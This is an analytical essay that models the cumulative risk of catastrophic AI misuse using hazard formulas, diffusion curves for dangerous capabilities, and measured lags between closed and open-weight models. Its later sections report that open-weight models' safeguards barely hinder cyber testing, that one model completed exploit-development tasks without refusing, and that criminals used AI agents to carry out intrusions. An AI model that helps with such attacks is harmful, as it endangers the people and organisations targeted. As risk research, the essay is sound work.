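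Actors with different rates are easy to include because, for rates up to about 0.1 per year, their hazards add. An actor with three times the usual rate counts as three ordinary actors, and one person with a 5% chance per year adds as much risk as 50,000 people with a one in a million chance each. The total can therefore depend heavily on a few determined people, and we cannot tell from a headcount whether they exist.

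The result depends as much on the rate of one in a million as on the number of people. Sotos considers this rate probably too low, but Righetti's estimates suggest that it is much too high. Even their higher average, about 17 in a billion, would give the 180,000 authors a median time to the event of about 226 years. Righetti's rates are also for causing an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people, which is easier than ending civilisation, so the rate for ending civilisation should be lower still.

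The historical record is also evidence against combining the largest pool with Sotos's rate. If 180,000 people had been capable since the start of 2016, each with a one in a million chance per year, the chance of reaching the end of 2026 without an attack would be about 14%. Nobody has caused even a much smaller epidemic on purpose in that time. The record is evidence only about the product of the pool and the rate, so it doesn't show which of them is too high.

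### A pool that keeps growing

Sotos's growing-pool model starts with E₀ entities and lets the number rise continuously at a rate r, so that it reaches E₀e^(ry) after y years. A constant pool accumulates E₀L actor-years over L years. The growing pool accumulates the area under its curve, E₀(e^(ry) − 1)/r. Both pools carry the same risk when these totals are equal. E₀ cancels, which leaves

L = (e^(ry) − 1)/r

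Solving for y gives

y = ln(1 + rL)/r

If L is the median survival time with a constant pool of actors, y is the median with a growing pool. The formula converts the time at which the risk reaches 1%, 5% or any other level in the same way.

Because growth is continuous, a pool that doubles every year has r = ln 2, or about 0.69, rather than 1. When growth is slow, r is close to the annual growth rate. For a pool that doubles every year from a starting hazard of 0.01 per year, L is 69 years and rL is about 48, so the median is ln(49)/0.69, or 5.6 years. The table gives the results for slower growth from the same starting hazard.

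| Growth of the pool | Size after ten years | Median survival | Ten-year risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | unchanged | 69 years | 9.5% |
| 2% a year | 1.2 times | 44 years | 10.5% |
| 10% a year | 2.6 times | 21 years | 15% |
| Doubles every five years | 4 times | 17 years | 19% |
| Doubles every two years | 32 times | 9.3 years | 59% |
| Doubles every year | 1,024 times | 5.6 years | over 99.9% |

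In these calculations, 0.01 is the hazard on the first day, not the peak hazard, as it is in the running example. Applying growth to a figure for a fully spread capability counts the spread twice.

When the pool grows quickly, the starting level matters much less. Halving the starting hazard delays the median by roughly one doubling time, however long the original wait was. With constant pools, the median waits for the 180,000 authors and the 2,755 billionaires are about 248 years apart. If both pools doubled every year, the medians would be 1.9 and 7.5 years, less than six years apart. How quickly others become capable would then matter more than who is capable today.

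The risk also depends on how the pool grows. If it grows each year by its original size instead of doubling, the median is 10.8 years rather than 5.6, and the ten-year risk is 45%. Either way, the pool is twice its original size after one year, so a count from that year alone would not show which kind of growth is occurring.

Growth of this kind cannot continue for long. A pool of 180,000 that doubled every year would exceed the world's population within 16 years. Sotos says that unbounded growth makes the model "nonsensical for even moderately large" periods, and marks this on a chart of the results by using dotted lines once the pool has grown a million-fold. That threshold is far too high for a large starting pool, since a million times 180,000 is 180 billion people.

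A realistic limit applies much sooner, because people also need money, skill and access to equipment. Yearly doubling would take the pool in Righetti's estimates from 89,000 to 981,000 in three and a half years. With Righetti's baseline hazard of about 0.0015 per year, unlimited doubling gives a median wait of 8.3 years, but the pool would have to reach about 29 million people. If growth stopped at 981,000 and newcomers were as dangerous as everyone else, the median would be about 44 years. The exponential formula is useful for the first few years of spread, but later estimates need a curve that levels off.

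### Independent actors and clustered attacks

Besides independence, Sotos's model assumes that the calculation ends with the first event and that nothing that happens before then changes the rate.

A calculation that stops at the first event works for estimating cumulative risk but not for estimating expected harm. When the cumulative hazard is 0.1, the chance of two or more independent events is only 0.5%. When the hazard is 2, the chance is 59%, so stopping at the first event misses much of the damage.

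Responses to failed attempts and smaller attacks can change the chance of a first event, whereas the response to the first event itself comes too late to do so. A foiled plot might lead to stricter screening of DNA orders, or it might give somebody else the idea. Sotos leaves out such effects and acknowledges the omission for near misses. Someone estimating the risk can include them by changing the hazard from the date when a response is likely, but whether to raise or lower it isn't obvious in advance.

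Independence is harder to defend. Independent events also bunch by chance, so irregular timing alone does not disprove it. The USGS page gives the example of the Embarras River in Illinois, where the gaps between floods with a one-in-ten annual chance ranged from 4 to 28 years over nearly a century. To detect real clustering, researchers have to compare the record with what independent events would produce.

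Porter and White (2012), in *Self-exciting hurdle models for terrorist activity*, made this comparison for Indonesia, including what is now Timor-Leste. There were 250 terrorist attacks in the 2,557 days from 1994 to 2000. Independent attacks at that average rate would be expected to fall on 238 days, but the actual attacks fell on only 158. The chance of at least one attack on a randomly chosen day was therefore 6.2%, rather than the 9.3% expected if attacks were independent.

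Part of that gap comes from coordinated attacks, including 36 on one day. The days with attacks were also closer together than long-term trends and the seasons could explain. Porter and White modelled this as the sum of a background rate and an extra risk that each attack creates and that fades with time. Statisticians call this a self-exciting or Hawkes process. They first used it to study contagion and predict earthquake aftershocks, according to *A review of mechanistic and data-driven models of terrorism and radicalization* (2019). *Parametric inference for the discretely observed multivariate Hawkes process* (2025) applies it to attacks in Afghanistan and Pakistan, and cites similar clustering in attacks by the FMLN in El Salvador and ETA in Spain, two groups with very different histories and aims.

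The effect on cumulative risk is simple to calculate if clusters are short compared with the window. Suppose each attack prompts half an additional attack on average. Those attacks prompt a quarter more, then an eighth, and the total comes to two attacks per cluster. If m is the average number of attacks in a cluster, the expected number of clusters is H/m, where H is now the expected number of attacks, and the chance of at least one attack is

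1 − exp(−H/m)

With 0.1 attacks expected over ten years, independent attacks give a 9.5% chance of at least one. Clusters of two give 4.9%.

This is consistent with the general formula, 1 − exp(−H(T)), which uses the hazard given that no event has happened yet. Before the first attack, only the background rate applies, and in this example it is half the long-run average. The error comes from treating the average count of attacks as the hazard of the first one.

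When attacks cluster in the same years, treating their average rate as a constant hazard can overstate the risk. For destructive computer worms, the historical average of about 13% a year gives a ten-year risk of 73% when treated this way. Only 6% of years had an attack, and using that share as the annual probability gives a ten-year risk of 46%. Survey estimates of the chance of "at least one" event in a year need no such correction because they already account for clusters within that year.

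A shared cause can have a similar effect without one attack leading to another. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that a violent movement lasts through the next decade and raises the hazard to 0.1 per year, and that the hazard is otherwise zero. The average hazard is still 0.01 per year, but the ten-year risk is 6.3% instead of the 9.5% that a constant hazard of 0.01 would give.

Clustering doesn't make the world safer in either case, because the expected number of attacks is unchanged and a second epidemic that arrives during the first could do more damage than it would alone. Porter and White describe long gaps between attacks followed by bursts of activity, so an estimate of p from a quiet period could leave out the conditions that produce most of the attacks and be too low.

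It is unclear how much of this applies to AI misuse. The terrorism data mostly cover conventional attacks, which people can imitate quickly, whereas making a pathogen takes months. But the release of a powerful open-weight model could give many people dangerous capabilities at once, as the leak of hacking tools did in 2017.

Independence may be a better approximation for the whole world than for one country. Clauset and Woodard (2013), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, forecast the chance that at least one attack between 2012 and 2021 would be as deadly as those of 11 September 2001. They treated the death tolls of attacks as independent draws from one fixed distribution. They argue that local conflicts are roughly independent of each other, so their peculiarities average out in the global record. They do not defend a constant rate of attacks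 in the same way, and they call it unlikely to be accurate in the long term. In their data, the number of deadly attacks rose from 180 in 1999 to 3,555 in 2006.

Their forecasts were far more sensitive to this rate than to the statistical model. Three models of how death tolls vary gave probabilities of 4% to 12% with 400 deadly attacks a year, 19% to 46% with about 2,000, and 64% to 94% with 10,000. Mohler (2013), in *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"*, also attributes the wide range mainly to uncertainty about how often attacks would occur. Mohler fitted a model in which the rate fluctuates around a long-run average, and found the middle scenario the most likely of the three. Estimating that average requires a record of past attacks. A new capability that is still spreading has no such record, so the estimator has to work out how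 the rate will change from a model of how the capability spreads.

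## Choosing a curve for the spread of the capability

A diffusion curve gives the size of the pool at every moment in the window. The easiest way to compare curves is to ask how long each actor is capable before the window closes. Somebody who gains the capability three years into a ten-year window contributes seven actor-years, and somebody who gains it in year 12 contributes none. If K people eventually become capable, then

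H(T) = p × K × (the average number of years they spend capable within the window)

Two curves with the same average therefore carry the same risk, even if their shapes differ. In the running example, where pK is 0.01 per year, each additional year in the average adds 0.01 to the cumulative hazard.

### Sudden steps and independent waits

The simplest curve is a step, where the pool is empty until a date s and then jumps to K, so H(T) = pK(T − s). A step at year 2 leaves eight years at the peak hazard and gives a ten-year risk of 7.7%. A step at year 7 gives 3.0%.

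A step curve suits a capability that people lack only because nobody has published a good enough model. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, compares the timing of five releases. The developers of Llama 3.1, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss published the weights on the day they announced the models. Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights eleven days after announcing it, and OpenAI published those of the largest version of GPT-2 after 264 days. But people may be able to download a model long before they can use it. Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators (specialised AI chips) for running Kimi K3, and few individuals have that many. Commey therefore allows for a lag between release and effective use. The lag differs between kinds of actor, so the step becomes a slope.

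For a model that its developer withholds, Commey uses exponentially distributed waiting times. Each actor has a constant chance per unit of time, λ, of obtaining a substitute, for example by stealing the weights, buying access through an intermediary or using a foreign release. The rates for separate routes add. The average wait is 1/λ, and the pool and cumulative hazard are

N(t) = K(1 − exp(−λt))

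H(T) = pK[T − (1 − exp(−λT))/λ]

Commey's illustrative rate for sophisticated attackers is 0.95 per year, an average wait of just over a year. In the running example, that gives a ten-year risk of 8.6%. An average wait of two years gives 7.7%, the same as a step at year 2. With an average wait of seven years, independent waits give 4.6%, compared with 3.0% for a step at year 7. The risk is higher with independent waits because many actors get access well before year 7, while those who get it after year 10 add nothing to the ten-year risk, however long they wait.

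This pool grows fastest on the first day. That is plausible for well-equipped groups looking for a substitute for one model, but not for people who must complete several stages in turn, such as learning a technique, buying equipment and practising. Hardly any of them finish every stage right away, so their pool grows slowly at first, speeds up and then levels off. Commey's formula also assumes that actors gain access independently, which rules out common shocks such as a public release of weights. An estimator who expects such a release should add a step to the curve.

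### Exponential and logistic growth

The logistic curve adds the limit that Sotos's exponential pool lacks. Its growth rate falls as the pool fills:

dN/dt = kN(1 − N/K)

N(t) = K / (1 + exp(−k(t − m)))

The midpoint, m, is the time when the pool reaches half its ceiling. The steepness, k, is the growth rate at the start, when the pool is tiny. The pool takes about 4.4/k years to go from 10% to 90% of the ceiling, which is 4.4 years if k is 1 and 2.2 years if k is 2.

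The exponential and logistic curves are nearly identical at first. With a midpoint at year 7 and a steepness of 1, the logistic curve gives the running example a ten-year risk of 3.0%. An exponential curve with the same early growth gives 18%, because by year 10 its pool is 20 times the logistic curve's ceiling.

The evidence for the logistic shape comes mostly from ordinary technologies. *Technology Diffusion* (Stokey, 2018) describes Zvi Griliches's 1957 study of hybrid corn in the United States. A logistic curve fits the corn's adoption well within each area, although some areas adopted it much faster than others.

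Several mechanisms can produce an S-shaped curve. People may learn from those who already use the technology, as in an epidemic, or they may differ in what they can afford, so that a falling price brings them in at different times. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, call the second mechanism the access effect. As training a model to a given performance gets cheaper, first large companies, then smaller ones and finally individuals can afford it. If most budgets lie in a middle range, with few far above or below it, a steady percentage fall in the cost produces an S-curve even if nobody learns from existing users.

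### The Bass model

Bass (1969), in *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables*, combined adoption that depends on earlier buyers with adoption that does not. If F is the share of eventual adopters who have already adopted, then

dF/dt = (1 − F)(a + bF)

The *coefficient of innovation*, a, is the rate at which people who have not adopted do so regardless of what others have done. The *coefficient of imitation*, b, measures how much that rate rises as others adopt. Most authors write them as p and q, including Langrené, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The dynamics of innovation diffusion*, but p already stands for the per-actor rate. Starting from no adopters, the solution is

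F(t) = (1 − exp(−(a + b)t)) / (1 + (b/a)exp(−(a + b)t))

and the pool is N(t) = K × F(t). A higher a brings early adoption forward, while a higher b mainly speeds up adoption later on, as *Too Human to Model* (2025) explains.

The Bass model includes two of the other curves as special cases. If b is zero, nobody influences anybody else, and the result is the curve for independent waits. If a is zero and a few people are already capable, the result is the logistic curve. Choosing between these curves therefore means judging how much capable people help others become capable. Somebody planning a mass-casualty attack has good reason to keep quiet, which suggests a low b. But people with no harmful aims publish guides and adapt models, and their work can help an attacker.

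Bass tested the model on eleven consumer durables and found that it predicted the size and timing of the sales peak well. *Diffusion of New Products* describes the same pattern across many products, services and countries. Typical values for consumer products are about 0.03 per year for a and 0.38 per year for b, so half the eventual adopters have the product after about six and a half years. These values give the running example a ten-year risk of 3.6%.

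There is little reason to expect dangerous AI capabilities to follow the same values. *Toward a new AI winter?* (2026) found few quantitative models of AI diffusion, and its examples concern patents, businesses and a university. Buying a product is also much easier than acquiring the ability to carry out a whole attack.

Fitting the curve to early data doesn't solve the problem either. *Accelerating the Adoption of Residential Solar Power Systems* (2026) tested how well five models predicted the number of households adopting solar panels in later quarters. The Bass model had an average error of 47%, against 16% for the best of the five. It did badly because adoption was at an early stage and had not yet formed an S-curve. With so little of the curve visible, many combinations of ceiling and speed fit the data about equally well.

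### Midpoint and steepness

The logistic curve is a good default for a capability that spreads gradually because it has a ceiling and a simple formula for the cumulative hazard. With no new defences, the hazard rate is pK/(1 + exp(−k(t − m))). Multiplying the top and bottom by exp(k(t − m)) gives

h(t) = pK × exp(k(t − m)) / (1 + exp(k(t − m)))

Apart from the constant pK, the numerator is now the derivative of the denominator divided by k. The area under the curve is therefore a logarithm:

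H(T) = (pK/k)[ln(1 + exp(k(T − m))) − ln(1 + exp(−km))]

With a midpoint at year 2 and a steepness of 2, the bracket is 15.98 after ten years. Multiplying by 0.01/2 gives a cumulative hazard of 0.0799 and a risk of 7.7%. With a midpoint at year 7 and a steepness of 1, the bracket is 3.05, the cumulative hazard is 0.0305 and the risk is 3.0%. The table shows the ten-year risk for other combinations.

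| Midpoint | Steepness 0.5 | Steepness 1 | Steepness 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 2 | 7.1% | 7.6% | 7.7% |
| Year 5 | 4.9% | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| Year 7 | 3.3% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| Year 12 | 0.62% | 0.13% | 0.009% |

With the midpoint at year 2, halving the steepness from 2 to 1 lowers the cumulative hazard only from 0.0799 to 0.0787. Delaying the midpoint by one year lowers it by about 0.01, more than eight times as much. With a gentler slope, some people become capable earlier and others later, and the extra actor-years from the first group nearly offset those lost from the second. They offset them completely when the midpoint is exactly halfway through the window.

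When the midpoint falls after the window, the risk depends heavily on steepness, because only the early tail of the curve lies within it. With a midpoint of year 12, the risk is about 70 times as high at a steepness of 0.5 as at a steepness of 2.

The comparison also depends on holding the midpoint fixed. An estimator may know more about today's pool and its growth than about the midpoint. If the starting pool is fixed instead, steepness matters a lot because it determines the midpoint. With a midpoint of year 2 and a steepness of 2, the pool starts at 1.8% of its ceiling and the risk is 7.7%. From the same starting pool, a steepness of 1 puts the midpoint at year 4 and lowers the risk to 5.8%, while a steepness of 0.5 puts it at year 8 and lowers the risk to 2.6%.

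*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) uses a logistic curve for an index of the technology that helps a state build nuclear weapons in secret. The index starts at 20 and has a ceiling of 120. With growth coefficients (the equivalent of k) of 0.23, 0.33 and 1.19 per year, the curve reaches its midpoint at about 7.0, 4.9 and 1.4 years. If detection improves at its usual pace, the chance of at least one undetected weapons programme in ten years is 16%, 23% and 33% respectively.

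A fivefold increase in the growth coefficient only doubles the risk. These scenarios assume a steady 0.05 attempts per year, of which at least 10% are detected, so the expected number of undetected attempts can't exceed 0.45 in a decade, however quickly the technology improves.

Allison and Herzog set the growth coefficient, k, at 0.23 to represent doubling every three years. But their index starts at a sixth of its ceiling, so it grows more slowly than k from the start and takes about four years to double. When growth is measured in a pool that is already a sizeable share of its ceiling, k equals the measured rate divided by (1 − N/K), where N is the pool's size and K is its ceiling.

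### What sets the ceiling

The ceiling can be far below the number of people who use the AI model, because many of them lack the equipment or money for an attack. Allison and Herzog cap their index because even "superintelligent design aids" would not remove the limits on materials and production. Computing costs matter too, although users of an openly released model pay only to run it. These costs can fall quickly. Pilz and colleagues note that training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

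AI may also weaken another barrier, tacit skill, which is practical knowledge that people pick up by doing and find hard to write down. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) warns that partial automation and the growing number of AI tools for biology may spread some of the specialised knowledge and laboratory skills whose scarcity has held back weapons development. It notes that experts still disagree about whether current systems would substantially help realistic attackers.

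A capable actor has to overcome every barrier, so removing one raises the ceiling only by the number of people whom no other barrier was stopping. Better instructions do little for someone who also lacks a laboratory. If equipment later became cheaper, many people could gain the capability at once, including some whom AI had already taught the skills.

If p, the midpoint m and the steepness k stay the same, doubling the ceiling doubles the cumulative hazard. If the estimator instead holds today's pool and its early growth fixed, a higher ceiling also takes longer to reach. Doubling the ceiling then raises the ten-year risk from 7.7% to 14% for the fast curve (midpoint at year 2, steepness 2), but only from 3.0% to 4.7% for the slow one (midpoint at year 7, steepness 1). Similarly, when Allison and Herzog raised their ceiling from 120 to 140, the expected number of undetected programmes rose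 by about 15% with the fastest growth and hardly changed with the slowest.

A peak hazard taken from a published annual probability already includes an assumption about how many people would have the capability, so adjusting it for the ceiling would account for that number a second time.

### Several groups of actors

Different groups can have their own rates and their own curves. With no new defences, the hazard is then

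h(t) = p₁N₁(t) + p₂N₂(t) + … = Σ pᵢNᵢ(t)

Sotos suggests this extension. The cumulative hazard is each group's rate times its actor-years, summed over the groups. A single average rate gives the same answer if each group's share of the pool stays constant, but it can be badly wrong if the groups become capable at different times.

Suppose half of the peak hazard of 0.01 comes from 10,000 specialists and half from a million other people, so that each specialist is 100 times as dangerous as each of the others. The specialists' curve has its midpoint at year 1 and a steepness of 2, while the larger group's has its midpoint at year 7 and a steepness of 1. The ten-year risk is 5.8%. Multiplying the whole pool by the average rate at the peak gives only 3.1%, because the early specialists are then assigned the same rate as everyone else. If the two groups swapped curves, the correct answer would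 still be 5.8%, but using the average rate would give 8.5%.

Commey distinguishes between sophisticated and opportunistic attackers, and the two groups may need different curves. Sophisticated attackers look for substitutes while a model is closed, so independent waiting times may describe them well. Opportunistic attackers mostly gain access when somebody releases the weights, so a step is more realistic for them.

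The balance between groups can also change as an attack gets easier. *Who Should We Fear More* models a biological release as a chain of steps, each of which an actor may fail. When there are many steps, powerful actors are the most likely source of an event, even though weaker actors far outnumber them. As the number of steps falls, weaker actors can quickly become the more likely source. For example, suppose 100 strong actors each have a 90% chance of passing each step, and 100,000 weak ones each have a 50% chance. The strong actors account for nearly seven times as many expected successes as the weak ones if there are 15 steps, but the weak ones account for about nine times as many as the strong if there are eight.

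An average rate based on today's specialists could also be too low if AI gives the capability to people who already want to cause harm. *Dark Speculation* (2025) attributes this concern, which Amodei shares, to the writer Holden Karnofsky. People with that intent may be few, but their rate could be thousands of times the average.

A constant low p is the wrong model for people who seek the capability in order to use it. They may attack soon after becoming capable, so the hazard from this group depends on how many people join it each year rather than on its total size. The hazard would peak while the capability is spreading fastest, then fall to a level set by the number of people who newly decide to cause harm.

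### A fixed capability or a moving frontier

Each of these curves describes the spread of one capability level, such as the ability to complete a particular laboratory task with AI's help. That spread eventually saturates, but the best AI models keep improving, and each new level can start its own curve.

Pilz and colleagues show how both happen together. In their example, a large company is the first to train a model with a dangerous capability, X. As training gets cheaper, a smaller company and then an individual can train one too. The same improvements let the large company do more with its budget (the performance effect), and it reaches a further capability, Y, before the others. Y then spreads as X did.

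When there are several levels of capability, the hazard is the sum of their curves, each with its own rate, ceiling, midpoint and steepness. Suppose a new level arrives every three years, with midpoints at years 2, 5 and 8, and each curve has a steepness of 2 and adds 0.01 per year to the hazard. The ten-year cumulative hazard is then 0.15, which gives a risk of 13.9%, compared with 7.7% for the first level alone. By year 10 the hazard is close to 0.03 per year, and it keeps rising if further levels arrive.

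Each curve should include only the hazard that its level adds. Many people who gain Y already have X, so counting their full hazard at both levels would overstate the total. The Norton–Bass marketing model, which Langrené and colleagues describe, addresses a similar overlap between successive generations of a product. In the model, buyers of the first generation move to the second as it spreads, so sales of the first eventually fall. If attackers likewise replace old tools with better ones, the hazard from the old level should fall as the hazard from the new one rises.

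If a new level makes the event more severe instead of more likely, capturing the difference requires a separate curve for a higher severity threshold.

The succession of levels may end. Pilz and colleagues point out that some tasks have a performance ceiling. Programs have recognised handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, and further improvement makes little practical difference. If a harmful task has a similar limit, followers catch up with the leaders and the hazard stops rising. Sotos doubts that biology will have such a limit, and suggests that there could be a long series of different attacks, each requiring its own defence.

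The choice of curve depends on what the annual figure describes. Righetti's estimate is for AI that passes stated thresholds, which is a fixed level of capability, so a single set of saturating curves fits. A figure for "AI misuse" in general isn't tied to a fixed level, and using a single logistic curve for it would mean assuming that no new dangerous capability arrives before the window closes.

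## Setting the speed of spread from evidence

A logistic curve needs a midpoint, and nobody has measured one for a dangerous AI capability. Researchers have measured the *release lag*, the time between a closed model reaching a capability level and an open-weight model matching it. Their results for 2025 and 2026 range from three to ten months. People still have to turn a downloaded model into the ability to carry out a whole attack. That stage probably takes longer than the release lag, and there is much less evidence about it.

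### Measuring the release lag

To measure a lag, researchers test an open-weight model, find the earlier closed model that performed about as well, and subtract one release date from the other. *Open-weight models* lists several such measurements by Epoch AI, a research organisation. Most use its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, came out in April 2026 and scored 151.6. Closed models had passed that score by November 2025, when Google released Gemini 3 Pro, so Kimi K2.6 was at least five months behind.

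The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models' cyber skills on 70 short tasks and on attacks against simulated company networks, which take many steps. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, with earlier closed models. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released four months before it. On the simulated networks, it matched only Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months before GLM-5.2.

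The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the same model. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) also puts the model's cyber skills level with Opus 4.6, but its overall capabilities level with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released six months earlier.

| Measured by | Date | Type of task | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General | 3 months |
| AISI | Most of 2025 | Cyber | 6 to 10 months |
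| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | Cyber | 4 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | General | 6 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |

Differences of a month or two between these figures mean little. Epoch AI's uncertainty range for Kimi K2.6 is 148 to 159, which includes the scores of both GPT-5 (August 2025) and GPT-5.5 (April 2026). The figures also don't form a single series, because AISI and Epoch AI used different tests and models. AISI found the cyber lag shrinking between 2025 and July 2026, while Epoch AI's later figure is near the top of AISI's range.

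### Why the figures differ

Estimates of the lag differ partly because they use different types of task. Open-weight models tend to do better on short, well-defined problems than on long ones. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5 on AISI's short tasks, but on the main simulated network it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a weaker model that was seven months old. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. Still, a real attack is more like the network than a short task, so the longer lag is probably more relevant.

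Well-known tests can also overstate a model's ability. Z.ai reported that GLM-5.2 scored between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on standard coding benchmarks, but the model did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on an unpublished software test written by CAISI.

CAISI found GLM-5.2 four months behind in cyber and also "significantly less capable than the strongest closed U.S. models". These findings are compatible because they use different comparisons. The lag is the age of the closed model that GLM-5.2 matched, while the second finding compares it with the best closed models of the day, which had improved sharply in the meantime. On a test of developing exploits, GLM-5.2 scored 21%, against 41% for GPT-5.5 and 57% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview, both of which date from April 2026.

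A model can therefore be only a few months behind in time but far behind in capability, and the capability gap can grow while the time lag stays the same. This may be why *Latest open artifacts (#21)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026) reported that CAISI saw the gap widening in its assessment of DeepSeek V4, two months before AISI reported a shorter lag. CAISI had compared capability scores across five subjects, while AISI had measured the lag in months in a single subject.

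The next open-weight leader, Moonshot's Kimi K3, shows the same pattern. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best closed models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. On the exploit test, Kimi K3 never reached the most serious level of control, while the best closed models reached it in about 20 of 41 cases.

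An estimator needs the lag for the level of capability that makes the harmful act possible. The measured lags are a fair guide if closed models reached that level through ordinary progress, but may be too short if they reached it through an unusual jump. AISI makes this point about Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and says its results do not predict whether open-weight models will repeat those gains. The lag may still have been short in this case. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, thinks Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, crossed the Mythos threshold, and its weights were available within half a year of the Mythos announcement.

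The published lags are also too short if the count should start when the capability first existed, because they start at a model's release. Developers have a model for some time before they announce it, and Anthropic first gave Mythos only to selected organisations. The published figures are right for a window that starts when a closed model comes out.

Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the lag ranging from four to 14 months. That series includes closed Chinese models, but the leading open-weight models of 2026 have been Chinese. A range of three months to a year, with a central value of half a year, covers every measurement in the table.

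### Why the lag is not the midpoint

The release lag ends on the day the open-weight model comes out. Hardly anyone has used the model by then, so the release belongs near the bottom of the curve. If an estimator treats a lag of half a year as the midpoint when the true midpoint is year 7, the running example's estimated ten-year risk rises from 3.0% to 8.6% (with a steepness of 1).

Before a model's published weights can be used in an attack, someone who wants to cause harm has to run the model on affordable hardware, connect it to working tools and supply whatever skill it lacks.

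**Hardware** adds little delay for cyber misuse. Large open-weight models need data-centre chips, which CAISI used to run GLM-5.2, but people can rent these chips or pay a company that hosts the model. AISI estimates that one long run against a simulated network costs $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 for the closed models they roughly match. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) describes using GLM-5.3 to produce working exploits for six releases of the Firefox browser at about $1,000 each.

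Rented computers and hosted models leave records, so a cautious attacker may prefer to wait for a model that runs at home. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the best AI within a year. That year is counted from the closed model's release, so it already includes the release lag. If the lag is six months, waiting for a model that runs on home hardware adds at most another six months.

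**Tools.** A model needs software that lets it run programs, read the results and keep going for hours. Until recently, many cheaper models could not use such software. *AI’s ‘middle class’ has gotten dramatically better at hacking* (Johnson, 2026) describes tests by the security company XBOW in which mid-priced models, some of them open-weight, could largely finish moderately complex tasks that their predecessors had failed six months earlier. Attackers can also buy the tools ready-made. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) reports that underground markets sell AI hacking services and models whose safeguards no longer work.

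Safeguards add little delay for open-weight models. They barely hindered AISI's tests, and GLM-5.2 refused none of CAISI's ten exploit-development tasks, although it refused most openly malicious requests.

AI appears to be replacing some of the skill that cyberattacks require. Anthropic found that attackers no longer need to be among the most sophisticated to operate across every stage of an attack. Its report *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* rates 33% of the actors it studied as medium risk or higher in the first six months and 56% in the second. Their use of AI also shifted from breaking in towards the harder work that follows. Anthropic studied only actors it had noticed and scored them with its own system, so the rise could partly reflect better detection.

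Biology is different because it requires manual skill as well as knowledge. The best evidence is still Active Site's randomised trial with 153 novices, which Hong and colleagues published in February 2026 as *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. About four people with AI and five without completed the core laboratory tasks. With so few successes, the data are compatible with AI making success from about a fifth as likely to nearly three times as likely. Because of this uncertainty, and because the trial tested only mid-2025 models, it gives little reason to think that current AI would not help.

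The study is more useful as evidence on timing. Only about 6% of the novices finished within eight weeks. If the same share of those remaining finished in each further eight weeks, half would be done after about 21 months. Practice might speed them up, or many might never finish. But they had a laboratory to work in, and the tasks were only part of what an attack would require, so a year and a half from release to practical use looks short for biology.

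Intent does not belong in the midpoint, because the per-actor rate, p, already covers willingness, and adding a delay for motive would count it twice. Records of actual attacks reflect every link at once, including intent, so they are hard to translate into a curve.

### What attackers have done so far

*AI Hacking Incidents* (2026) collects published reports of cyberattacks in which the attackers are known or credibly suspected to have used AI. It lists 5 for 2023, 27 for 2024, 80 for 2025 and 177 for 2026 up to 17 November. The number of attacks in which AI itself did some of the work rose from none in 2024 to 13 in 2025 and 79 in 2026. Scaled to a full year, the 2026 figure is nearly seven times the 2025 figure, which is a continuous growth rate of about 1.9 per year.

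The count is not good enough evidence for setting the steepness at 1.9, although that is close to the steepness of 2 in the running example's fast curve. The count includes fraud with cloned voices and faked video, especially in the early years. Its compilers warn that it shows what people noticed and wrote up, and interest in AI attacks has grown along with the attacks. Only 57 of the 289 incidents have reports from two or more independent publishers. The number of attacks can also rise because the same people attack more often.

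The count could also be too low. *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* argues that defenders will see less as attackers leave hosted models. If so, the record would be least complete for open-weight models, which matter most for the spread.

Individual cases show that some people get through the whole chain within months. Forlini's *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks* (2026) describes an attacker whose AI agents tried to break into more than 1,200 websites from late September 2026 and succeeded at about 100 companies. The attacker used DeepSeek and Claude models and spent about $5,000, or $50 per breach. The Hacker News' *Exposed Infrastructure Reveals How Ransomware Affiliates Used AI Agents to Execute Intrusions* (2026) describes criminals who targeted an estimated 62 organisations, approving the steps their AI agents proposed. These attackers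 are early adopters, though, and the midpoint depends on how long the typical member of the eventual pool takes.

Sanabria (2026), in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, saw no increase by mid-September in attacks that used previously unknown flaws. Sanabria's explanation is that criminals avoid extra work and can still make money easily from old, unpatched flaws. If so, people can have a capability long before they use it.

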